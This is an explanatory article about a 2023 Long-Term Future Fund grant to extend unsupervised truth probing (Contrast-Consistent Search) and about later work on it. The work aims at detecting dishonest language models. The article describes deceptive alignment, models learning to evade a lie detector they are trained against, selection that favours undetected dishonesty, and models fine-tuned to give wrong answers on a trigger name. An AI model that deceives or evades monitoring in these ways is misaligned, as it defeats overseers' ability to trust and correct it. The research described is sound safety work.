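# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 grant to extend "Discovering Latent Knowledge"

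## What did the four researchers want to extend?

In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaking fund within EA Funds, awarded $167,480 to Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos. The money was for six-month stipends to continue a project on checking AI systems for dishonesty, according to the fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

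As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and the final layer's list determines which words the model produces. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the activations and study them. A common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that takes the activations for a piece of text and predicts one property of that text, such as whether a film review is favourable. Researchers usually build a probe by labelling some examples by hand and fitting the classifier to the labels. The four grantees wanted a probe for truth, and they started from a method that needs no labels.

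Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report facts that its computation uses but its ordinary outputs leave out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people like best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the system's computation must account for the tampering, even though the footage doesn't reveal it.

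According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, the most common approach in practice is some variation on asking the model what it thinks. One could train a model to answer such questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct. Christiano and colleagues explain why this may fail. Training might produce a "direct translator", which puts the model's own picture of events into human terms, but it might equally produce a "human simulator", which computes what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so labels from those cases cannot distinguish them. If the labellers make even one mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

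A probe trained on human labels has the same problem. The labels may be wrong, and even correct ones may teach the probe to track what people believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (the DLK paper), Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that uses no labels. They were less ambitious in one respect than Christiano and colleagues, who sought a strategy that works in the worst case in the ELK report. The DLK paper treats the problem as an empirical one on which researchers can make progress with existing models.

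### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, relies on the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Few other properties of a text behave this way, so CCS searches the model's activations for something that does, in the hope that it is truth.

The search begins with contrast pairs. To make one, the researcher writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻). One text is true and the other false, but nobody has to label which is which. The researcher runs both texts through the model without changing its weights and records the activations at the last token (the final word or word fragment).

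The next step is normalisation. The texts in a pair differ in truth, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Burns and colleagues therefore compute the average activation over all the "Yes" texts and subtract it from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, a probe could satisfy all the conditions below by giving 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No", regardless of which were true. After the subtraction, a linear probe's raw score has the same average over both groups, so it can no longer separate them this way.

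The probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and maps the total to a number p between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a text whose activations lie further along it gets a higher p. If CCS works, this is a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate.

Two penalties shape the weights during training:

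- consistency loss: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence loss: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that returns 0.5 for every input achieves this, so CCS also uses a confidence loss, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The confidence loss would not be enough alone either, because a probe that returns 0 for every input minimizes it. CCS adds the two losses and averages the sum over all the contrast pairs.

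Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text about cats a probability of 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. A probe that returns 0.5 for both texts has a consistency loss of zero but a confidence loss of 0.25, so training pushes away from it. To choose an answer, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Here the average is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so CCS chooses "Yes".

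The training still cannot determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that returns 1 for every false statement and 0 for every true one also has a loss of zero. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one, which uses a little label information. They also describe a way to avoid using labels in principle. If two statements land in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group it lands in is the false one. This works only if the model handles "and" correctly.

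### What Burns and colleagues found

"Discovering Latent Knowledge" tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topic, inference between sentences, story completion, question answering and common sense. It used 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with about nine different phrasings of the prompt per dataset. It trained the probe on 60 per cent of the examples and tested it on the rest. It compared CCS with "zero-shot" answering, which takes whichever answer the model gives the higher probability. Calibrating these answers so that half came out each way raised zero-shot accuracy by about five points. An ordinary probe trained with labels served as an upper bound.

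| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Probe with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The main result is a four-point gain in mean accuracy, from 67.2% to 71.2%. The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The gain is real but uneven, since T5 alone accounts for more than half of it, and without T5 the average gain would be under two points. The probe with labels still scores 12.5 points higher than CCS. The paper was striking because a method with no labels and no access to the model's answers could compete at all. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much from one phrasing of a prompt to another.

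A different experiment matters more for catching dishonesty. Burns and colleagues put a string of absurd questions and answers before each prompt (one said the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon), hoping the model would imitate the nonsense and answer wrongly. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe may have been reading the right answer beneath a wrong output. But Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the model may simply have done worse because the input was unfamiliar. The result also depended on which part of the network the activations came from. With activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the network that produces the output, CCS accuracy fell too, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

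A probe that CCS had trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy when Burns and colleagues tested it on other datasets, which suggests that it had found something common to many tasks. A simpler method did nearly as well as CCS, with 70.1% accuracy. It takes the difference in activations within each contrast pair and uses the direction in which these differences vary most as the probe. Burns and colleagues read this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature inside the models. But in data where some other feature is more prominent than truth, a probe might pick up that feature instead, a concern that later experiments examined.

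Burns and colleagues illustrate how this could lead to a lie detector with the example of AI agents that learn to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players have reasons to lie to one another. Such an agent may send deliberately misleading messages, so asking it for the truth doesn't help, but its activations may still encode that a message is false. To check a claim, one would write an affirmed and a denied version, run both through the model and read the probe. If the agent promises to support an ally and the probe gives that promise, say, a 0.1 probability of being true, the promise deserves suspicion.

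The check assumes that the model can tell whether the claim is true and that it computes this while processing the text. Burns and colleagues concede that it is unclear when these conditions hold. They did not test CCS on any model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also criticizes how the paper scored the probe. The paper compared the probe's answers with the correct answers, which reflect the model's knowledge accurately only if the model is right about everything. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would lose points wherever those beliefs were wrong.

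### The team's request for comments

Hänni, Kozaronek, Laurito and Kaklamanos took up the paper in SERI MATS (later MATS), a mentorship programme for new alignment researchers, where John Wentworth mentored them. By late February 2023 they had posted a list of ideas and asked for criticism. *[RFC] Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"* describes Hänni as the group's theorist, Laurito and Kozaronek as its experimentalists, and Kaklamanos as its "distiller", who writes up and presents results. They had begun running the original paper's published code to see whether they got the same numbers, and were also writing their own implementation.

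The four researchers listed many proposals of uneven quality and asked which to drop. The first was to replace the averaging rule with a check on which of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) is larger. This could not have changed any verdict, because ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)] exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) exceeds p(x⁻). Other proposals were more substantial. The team wanted to try the probe on bare questions and bare propositions, since the paper had used only questions with an answer attached. They also suggested mixing in a few statements with known labels, such as "1+1=2", and penalising the probe when it got them wrong. That would keep the method mostly unsupervised while settling which end of the direction means "true".

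Another group of ideas concerned mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs. CCS finds where a network represents truth, but not how the network computes it. Hänni and colleagues proposed feeding a model passages in which true and false sentences alternate, to see at which positions in the text the truth of each sentence can be read, and whether it spreads out in deeper layers. They also considered an experiment in which they would tell the model that X is a glarg if and only if X is a schmutzel, and that X is a glarg, then ask whether X is a schmutzel. The answer should be "yes". They would then push the activations for the second statement towards "false" along the truth direction and see whether the answer flipped. Hänni thought this was unlikely to work.

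The proposal with the most theory behind it was to replace the confidence loss, and the fund's evaluator later singled it out. That loss pushes every probability towards 0 or 1, which is wrong for anything uncertain. The sensible probability for "My next coin toss will land heads" is 0.5, but CCS gives that answer a penalty of 0.25, as in the example above. Simply deleting the confidence loss, however, would again let a probe return 0.5 for every statement without penalty.

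The team's solution was to use two propositions at once. Let P be "2+2=4" and Q be "cats are mammals". Exactly one of the four combinations "P and Q", "P and not-Q", "not-P and Q" and "not-P and not-Q" is true, so their probabilities must sum to 1. A probe that gives every text the same number can meet this condition only with 0.25. The original condition, that P and not-P sum to 1, requires 0.5, so no constant answer satisfies both. A probe can still express genuine uncertainty. For example, it can give the four combinations 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, which sum to 1 and are consistent with 0.7 for P and 0.3 for not-P. The team also proposed a stronger version that requires this consistency, so the probability of P must equal that of "P and Q" plus that of "P and not-Q", and likewise for not-P.

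This blocks constant answers, but a probe that returns 0.5 for every simple statement and 0.25 for every statement with an "and" in it, whether or not the statements are true, still meets all of these conditions, including the stronger ones. Normalising simple and compound statements separately would rule out that solution for a linear probe, but the team suspected that normalisation might not make sense for bare propositions. One commenter worried that the available models might be so bad at handling "and" and "or" that a linear probe could not read the truth of compound statements from them.

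Hänni saw in this a general recipe, which was to write down the relations that a concept must obey and then search the network for whatever obeys them. The request for comments suggests that this might find a sense of direction in an image classifier or, "in the hyperoptimistic limit", an agent's goals. Hänni developed the recipe on the group's behalf in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* (February 2023), but warned that nobody had yet run the experiments the framework suggested.

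Hänni and colleagues themselves raised the problem that more than one thing may satisfy the relations this method uses. A language model can write in the voice of many characters, and each character's beliefs are also consistent under negation, so CCS might recover the beliefs of a simulated scientist or newspaper. They proposed to have a model write as North Korean state news, use labels to find how the model represents truth according to that source, and compare the result with the direction from CCS.

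The bluntest commenter under the post would first check whether the method robustly measures truth, or only something that happens to correlate with truth in these datasets. The commenter's default assumption for machine-learning papers is that "you are not measuring what you think you are measuring". The team's mentor, Wentworth, wrote an essay with that phrase as its title. It describes how Wentworth tested changes to a start-up's sign-up page and then discovered that slow servers, which nobody had been watching, had a massive effect on sign-ups.

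A second commenter suggested that the probe might be detecting how expected a completion is, which would correlate with truth because correct answers turn up more often than wrong ones in ordinary text. Testing the probe on phrases such as "Take me out to the ball ___", which have an obvious ending but no truth value, could show whether this is so. The paper contains no such test.

Another commenter pointed out that many of the team's proposals amounted to "change something and see whether accuracy improves", and that a gain of five per cent would be little evidence that the approach had a future. The commenter advised the team to look for cases where CCS fails outright and work on the simplest of them. Adding labelled data would then help diagnose the failure. If the probe still fails with plenty of labels, it cannot find an encoding of truth in the activations, perhaps because it is too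 simple. If it succeeds with labels, the encoding is there, but the consistency conditions are too weak to pick it out.

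## Why did the Long-Term Future Fund pay for the project?

When the Long-Term Future Fund decided on the grant in March 2023, the four researchers had a long list of ideas and had started a replication. The $167,480 was to pay for six more months of their time. Bergal and colleagues don't say how the team divided the money, but an even split would be $41,870 each, or about $6,980 a month.

As a rule of thumb, especially for new and unproven grantees, the fund's managers offered stipends of roughly 70% of what they thought the person would earn for similar work in industry in the same location. If the applicant had asked for about that much, the manager agreed. If not, the manager considered changing the amount, and was more willing to cut it than to raise it. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, and the director of EA Funds, Caleb Parikh, then reviewed the amount.

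If the four received exactly 70% of what they would have earned in industry, those salaries would have averaged about $120,000 a year. That is far less than the $400,000 or more that Parikh thought some grantees could earn at AI laboratories. The stipend also had to cover things an employer usually pays for, such as health insurance. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more for this reason. But he was also wondering whether the fund should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talented people. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had financed many projects of this kind, had collapsed in November 2022, and lower stipends would leave the fund better able to survive such shocks.

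Other researchers from SERI MATS received similar sums per person. Nicky Pochinkov got $50,000 for six months in September 2022, and Jeremy Gillen got $40,000 for six months in October. The grant to Hänni and the others was large because it paid for four people. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000, and this grant was four and a half times that. The only bigger grant in the payout report's list for March 2023 was $195,000 in seed funding for Leap Laboratories, a new interpretability organisation.

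Over those sixteen months the fund accepted 50.0% of the applications that passed an initial screening, or 37.4% of all applications. The March 2023 decision was harder than these averages suggest. The fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money for long-term projects became scarcer, and Bergal estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of its earlier grants that year. Applications also rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. In the eleven months after April 2023 the acceptance rate after screening fell to 23.7% (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar.

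There may have been a second grant for the same project. The only evidence is an aggregator's copy of EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which includes $32,650 for Jonathan Ng. That would bring the total to $200,130. The aggregator dates both grants January 2023, but the payout report gives a March decision date for the main one. The aggregator may have recorded only the quarter. The payout report contains no grant of $32,650, and its only entry for Ng is $16,000 from August 2022 to learn machine-learning skills and visit Berkeley.

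### What Larsen expected from a truth probe

Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the fund, evaluated the application and published the reasoning. He asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed.

Larsen considered ELK an important part of the alignment problem. He thought a solution could apply directly to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue other goals later. But he didn't expect the DLK paper's approach to contribute much to a full solution. Even if things went well, he expected only an "average case" solution, by which he meant a detector that would fail once developers explicitly trained a model against it.

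Training against a lie detector means penalising the model whenever the detector flags a lie. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by lying in a way the detector doesn't recognise. Both bring the penalty to zero, so the detector's verdicts alone don't push the model towards honesty. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, a paper from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector can produce either honest models or models that evade it, depending on the detector's accuracy and how developers train the model. Larsen was therefore right about the danger, but his flat prediction of failure was too strong.

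Larsen thought the remaining benefit was slightly better monitoring. He imagined a company on the verge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with systems that were plainly capable and dangerous. He expected it to be apparent by then that such systems had incentives to seek power and deceive people, because both are useful for almost any goal. A truth probe might help the company notice this, but wouldn't help it build a system without the problem. The company would then have to choose between carrying on and training against its own detector. Larsen still thought progress on detection was good, because it could help people push for a halt before the company reached AGI.

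This argument works only if a company, or someone with power over it, is willing to act on the warning. Stopping would be expensive, so the company would have a strong incentive to look for flaws in the evidence. In early 2023 it would have found them easily, because the probes that Burns and colleagues trained still made many mistakes and nobody had tried them on a model that was lying. A much better probe would be harder to dismiss, but the fund was paying for an early step towards one.

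A company could also undermine the probe without training against it directly. If it discarded every model the probe flagged and trained another until one passed, it would be selecting for honest models, but also for models whose dishonesty the probe misses. The pressure is weaker than in direct training, since the company learns only whether each finished model passed. Still, monitoring a model and optimising against the monitor are less distinct than Larsen's two options suggest.

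Larsen described the DLK paper's direction as one that is "supposed to" represent truth, but he didn't discuss whether it did, a more basic question that commenters under the team's post had already raised. If it did not, the probe could fail as an ordinary monitor, even on a model that nobody had trained to evade it. Larsen's "average case" was optimistic in assuming that the method would work under normal conditions.

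### Why he backed this team

Larsen had less evidence for judging the team's chances of success. He called their output at SERI MATS reasonable, including the unfinished replication. Their application was not very specific, so he looked at the ideas in their post and picked out two. One was to connect the paper to mechanistic interpretability, which seemed hard to him, though he thought some tinkering with activations might help. The other was to replace the confidence loss by using two propositions at once.

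He wrote that these ideas "don't seem amazing" but were reasonable things to try. He expected most of the benefit to come from the team closely studying model internals and its own results, and then trying again. With luck, this would lead to better ideas than those in the post.

One commenter under the post by Hänni and colleagues had very roughly ranked the proposals by how exciting they were, and had put Larsen's two favourites at the bottom. Mechanistic interpretability came last because it seemed so hard in general, although the commenter thought some narrower questions might be tractable. Improvements to the loss came second to last. The commenter agreed that the confidence loss wasn't quite right and called CCS "more of a prototype than something ready for practice", but was more interested in how the method behaves when a model is simulating someone else's perspective, and in extending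 it to concepts other than truth. The disagreement matters less because Larsen expected the team to move beyond its initial ideas anyway, but it does show that the choice of direction was still open when the fund agreed to pay.

Larsen's stated reservation was that none of the four had an established research record, though they had published several papers. The fund explicitly welcomed people early in their careers, so this did not rule them out, but it left Larsen with weaker evidence than his colleagues had for some of the other large grants in the same payout report. Habryka strongly disagreed with the research direction of Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, but approved $220,000 for him because his earlier work had yielded more insight than Habryka had expected. The four researchers also had no finding comparable to the one that was the main reason for Leap Laboratories' grant.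 Its founder, Jessica Rumbelow, had worked with Matthew Watkins during SERI MATS to discover "anomalous tokens", fragments of text that make language models behave strangely.

The team had strong references from Collin Burns and John Wentworth, which made Larsen "a lot more excited about the project". He was excited to give the team a chance and see how they did, and he was generally enthusiastic about teams trying alignment research. He was lukewarm about the method and the ideas, so the references probably persuaded him.

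Both referees were in a good position to judge, but neither was independent of the project. Burns was the first author of the paper that the team wanted to extend and could tell whether they had understood it. But Burns also had good reason to welcome a team that wanted to develop the method. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, an essay for alignment researchers, Burns argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might even recover superhuman beliefs from a model. Wentworth had mentored the team and had seen how they worked, but he was recommending his own students. Larsen did not say what either referee wrote, so it's unclear whether they were praising the team's ability or the plan.

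Larsen also had a connection to Wentworth that he doesn't mention in his assessment. According to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, he was a scholar under Wentworth in the summer of 2022 and took part again in the Winter 2023 cohort, under the researcher Nate Soares. The four grantees were working with Wentworth in the programme that winter, so Larsen may have met them there.

The fund had already made grants within the same circle. It gave SERI MATS $316,000 in June 2022 and Wentworth $180,000 for a year's research that September. It had also helped pay for an event for the winners of an ELK contest. Parikh wrote in the payout report that SERI MATS offered fewer natural routes into a managed job than an internship at an organisation would, and that many of its scholars had later received LTFF grants for independent projects. The grant to Hänni and the others followed this pattern.

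Some of this closeness was deliberate. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund, which has since closed, relied largely on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it wanted to fund, and only a minority of it on grantmaking. It argues that full-time grantmakers rarely understand the work deeply enough to back promising ideas that others overlook. In a small field, evaluators chosen this way will often know the applicants' mentor, as Larsen did. This doesn't mean that the references were wrong, but a third opinion from someone who studied probes and had no stake in CCS would have cost very little compared with $167,480, and that person might have asked whether the probe was finding truth at all.

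Larsen also didn't say what the four would have done without the money. He did consider this for Joseph Bloom, who received $50,000 for six months of interpretability research. Larsen thought Bloom would look for other funding and, if he found none, try for an engineering job at an AI safety organisation. He encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs because he believed that working in an organisation is generally more productive than independent research, but he thought Bloom was unlikely to get one because there was so much competition. If the same was true of Hänni, Kozaronek, Laurito and Kaklamanos, the grant let them do research they would otherwise have had to give up. But Larsen's view of independent research would count against paying any of them to work independently if they could have joined an established group.

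## What came of the work on unsupervised truth probes?

Hänni's method for finding concepts in a network has a precedent in philosophy called Ramsification. Ramsification takes a theory with many undefined terms, containing sentences such as "electrons have charge" and "electrons cause lightning", and gives the terms whatever meanings make as many of the sentences true as possible. Hänni saw that some contrived meaning will probably fit the sentences as well as the intended one. Hänni therefore proposed searching only among features that a trained network has learned, since a network that has learned something useful should contain many sensible concepts.

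One of Hänni's own examples, a way to find a model's preferences, had the same difficulty. One could look for a feature that ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies decision theory's requirements for a rational agent. But ranking lotteries by the expected value of any quantity meets these requirements, so the search might find the expected amount of money or something else instead of the model's preferences. Hänni was more hopeful about truth and thought that consistency alone might be enough to find a model's beliefs.

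For the next few weeks, the team planned to work on the experiments in its request for comments and on ways to check what its probes were measuring. There seems to be no published report on the replication. In a later exploratory project, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues adapted the CCS loss to game-playing agents to find a direction that represents how good the agent's current situation is. They had some success in the late layers of the critic, the network that estimates this during training. In the critic's early layers, and in the network that chooses the moves, more prominent features often interfered.

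### VINC-S

In spring 2023, researchers at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make CCS more robust. The resulting method, VINC-S, has nine authors, including Laurito. Laurito's authorship and the timing are its only connections to the grant.

They started from the simpler method in the DLK paper, which uses the direction in which the differences within contrast pairs vary most, known as the top principal component. This had seemed to have little to do with logic, but EleutherAI's account of VINC-S shows a connection through a standard identity:

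Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Let A be a probe's scores for the "Yes" texts and B its scores for the "No" texts. The left-hand side is large if both sets of scores are spread out and a high score for one text in a pair tends to go with a low score for the other. The first condition resembles the confidence loss in CCS, and the second resembles the consistency loss.

VINC-S gives each of these a separate, adjustable weight and adds two more terms. One rewards the probe for giving similar scores to paraphrases of the same statement. The other uses labelled examples, where they exist, to push the average scores of true and false statements apart. Hänni and colleagues had listed both ideas in their request for comments. VINC-S calculates the best direction directly, as the leading eigenvector of a matrix. CCS instead improves a random starting point step by step, and its results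 can vary a lot from run to run.

The test used models that come closer to lying than any in the DLK paper. Mallen and Belrose had fine-tuned them for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" does. The VINC-S researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob. They measured the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

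Averaged over all layers, the best versions of VINC-S reached 0.648, the principal-component method reached 0.611, and a probe that compares the average activations of labelled true and false statements reached 0.63. The differences are small, and all three figures are poor for a lie detector. The researchers called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

Negation consistency made the results worse, and the best versions gave it no weight. Variance helped, although the researchers had suspected it would be useless because it lacked a principled justification. These results count against the rationale for CCS, which was that truth obeys the logic of negation. One weakness of the test is that the researchers trained the probes on activations recorded after an answer had been added to the prompt, and the models had not been fine-tuned on such inputs.

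### Why a low loss is not enough

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, December 2023), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, attacked that rationale more directly. It proved that a probe can track any yes-or-no property of the questions and still satisfy the CCS conditions perfectly.

A probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text whenever a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse otherwise. "Are birds reptiles?" has 16 letters, so the probe would give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". The probabilities sum to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero, but the answer is wrong.

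A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Reversing any CCS probe's answers to any set of questions, by replacing each probability p with 1 − p, leaves the loss unchanged. The theorem requires a corrected confidence loss, because the original favours low probabilities. In the earlier example, the probe gave the two texts about cats 0.9 and 0.2. Reversing these to 0.1 and 0.8 would lower the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02.

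The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that CCS would find them. A linear probe can use only what the model represents along some direction, and it's hard to see why a model would have a direction for "an even number of letters, followed by Yes". Hänni's remedy of searching only among learned features relies on much the same argument. Farquhar and colleagues accept that training might favour truth but see no theoretical reason to expect it, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

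Farquhar and colleagues first experimented with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The contrast pairs described each review as positive or negative. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance, 50%, with them. The researchers also trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting points, and many of these sorted the reviews perfectly by which word had been added.

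Real datasets don't look like this, so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her verdict on a review. Farquhar and colleagues had chosen the verdict at random. The prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's verdict, largely regardless of the review. This result is less strange than the first, because the prompt implies that the speaker will copy Alice too. The probes may have been detecting which answer this speaker would plausibly give, much as one commenter had suggested under the team's post, but that would still make them useless for checking whether the answer is true. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

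In a subtler version, the prompt used examples to show that Alice names the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It did not include her answer to the question being asked. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned to give Alice's answer. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made similar predictions to the principal-component method, which has no explicit consistency loss. Together with the VINC-S results, this suggests that the DLK paper's results came mostly from its use of contrast pairs.

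In *Discussion*, a companion post to their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had been keen to apply CCS themselves. But by then, in a poll among themselves, they put the probability that CCS would not be directly helpful for alignment strategies at over 95%. They put the same probability at 70% for the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency.

A later reviewer on LessWrong also judged plain CCS unpromising and credited the contrast pairs for its performance. The reviewer objected that Burns and colleagues had used the test data to decide which end of each direction meant "true", so CCS could never score below chance, while the methods they compared it with could. The reviewer still thought the DLK paper made a significant contribution, partly by showing that simple experiments could make progress on a problem many people had considered intractable.

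### How Cluster-Norm removes a distracting feature

Laurito and Hänni, with three co-authors, offered a partial answer to the challenge in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024). They accepted that unsupervised probes follow whatever is most prominent, and proposed removing distracting features from the activations before training the probe.

"Banana" distracts a probe even though both texts in a pair end with it, which should cancel its effect when one compares them. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this happens because models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". If so, changing "positive" to "negative" shifts the activations one way in the Banana prompts and another way in the Shed prompts.

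A toy example shows the problem and the solution. Suppose the difference between the two texts in a pair has just two coordinates. The first is +1 if "positive" is the correct answer and −1 if "negative" is. The second is +3 if the prompts end in "Banana" and −3 if they end in "Shed". There are four kinds of pair, and we can assume they are equally common:

| | "Positive" is correct | "Negative" is correct |
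|---|---|---|
| Banana | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Shed | (1, −3) | (−1, −3) |

The average over all the pairs is (0, 0), so the normalisation in the DLK paper changes nothing. The variance is 9 along the distracting axis and 1 along the truth axis, so the principal-component method finds the distracting axis, and CCS tends to do the same. But the average is (0, 3) for the Banana pairs and (0, −3) for the Shed pairs. Subtracting each group's own average removes the distraction, leaving (1, 0) when "positive" is correct and (−1, 0) when "negative" is.

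In practice, nobody tells the method which prompts belong together. It has to work this out from the activations:

1. It averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. One text is true and the other false, so the contribution of truth should cancel, as should the difference between "positive" and "negative". Whatever the texts share remains, including "Banana" or "Shed".
2. It groups pairs with similar averages, using a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself.
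3. Within each group, it normalises the "positive" and "negative" texts separately, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. It trains a probe on the result, using either CCS or the principal-component method.

Clustering the individual texts instead might separate true texts from false ones, and the normalisation would then remove the difference the probe is meant to find. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on truth not affecting the averages, which seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation.

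Subtracting each group's average also causes a problem if the distraction is correlated with truth. Suppose every Banana review in the toy example is positive and every Shed review is negative. Then the only differences are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the subtraction leaves (0, 0) for every review. The experiments avoid this because Laurito and colleagues assigned the words and opinions at random. But in real data, misleading features, such as a popular opinion that is usually right, may well be correlated with truth.

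### What the tests found

Laurito and colleagues repeated Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, mainly on Mistral-7B, a model about a tenth of Chinchilla's size. They used the new normalisation only in training and tested every probe on activations with the ordinary normalisation, so the distraction was still present during testing. The table shows average accuracy on film reviews (first two columns) and on general claims, including common misconceptions (last two columns).

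| Method | Random words (%) | Alice's opinion (%) | Default question (%) | "Professor Smith" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 | 66 | 76 |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 77 | 77 | 65 | 76 |
| Principal component | 51 | 68 | 66 | 79 |
| Principal component with Cluster-Norm | 81 | 69 | 66 | 79 |
| Probe with labels | 94 | 85 | 81 | 81 |

In the experiment with random words, Cluster-Norm closed more than half of the gap between each unsupervised method and the probe trained with labels. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, it helped CCS a great deal but barely changed the principal-component method. Results on five other models were broadly similar, though the gains were smaller in the experiment with Alice's opinion, and there Cluster-Norm made the probes worse on one model, Phi-2.

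With Alice's opinion in the prompt, the probe was right 77% of the time, but Mistral-7B was right only 59% of the time when Laurito and colleagues asked it for the sentiment. The probe therefore recovered information that the model's answers did not reflect, which is what the four grantees had originally hoped for.

However, Laurito and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original problem. On Mistral-7B, only a few ordinary CCS probes tracked Alice's stated opinion, and most scored around chance. In the version where Alice dislikes capitalism, no probe tracked her answers. Ordinary CCS was generally accurate there, and the principal-component method was correct on every question about companies, even though the model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 96% to 39%. This is strong evidence for the original approach, at least for this model and task.

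They think the discrepancy is most likely due to model size. Mistral-7B may not represent Alice's implied opinion prominently enough to interfere with a probe, whereas Chinchilla does. They did not test a model as large as Chinchilla, so this is still a guess. If it is right, unsupervised probes would become less reliable as models improve, a serious drawback for a safety method.

The last two columns show that the accuracy of the unsupervised methods depends on the wording of the prompt, a problem that Cluster-Norm does not solve. One prompt presented the answers as those of Professor Smith, who had instructions to research each claim carefully and avoid common myths. This raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 76%, with or without Cluster-Norm. Most of the improvement seems to come from the instructions, because CCS still reached 73% when Laurito and colleagues kept them but left out the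 professor. The probe trained with labels scored 81% on all three prompts, so the information was available each time, but the unsupervised methods recovered less of it with the default question.

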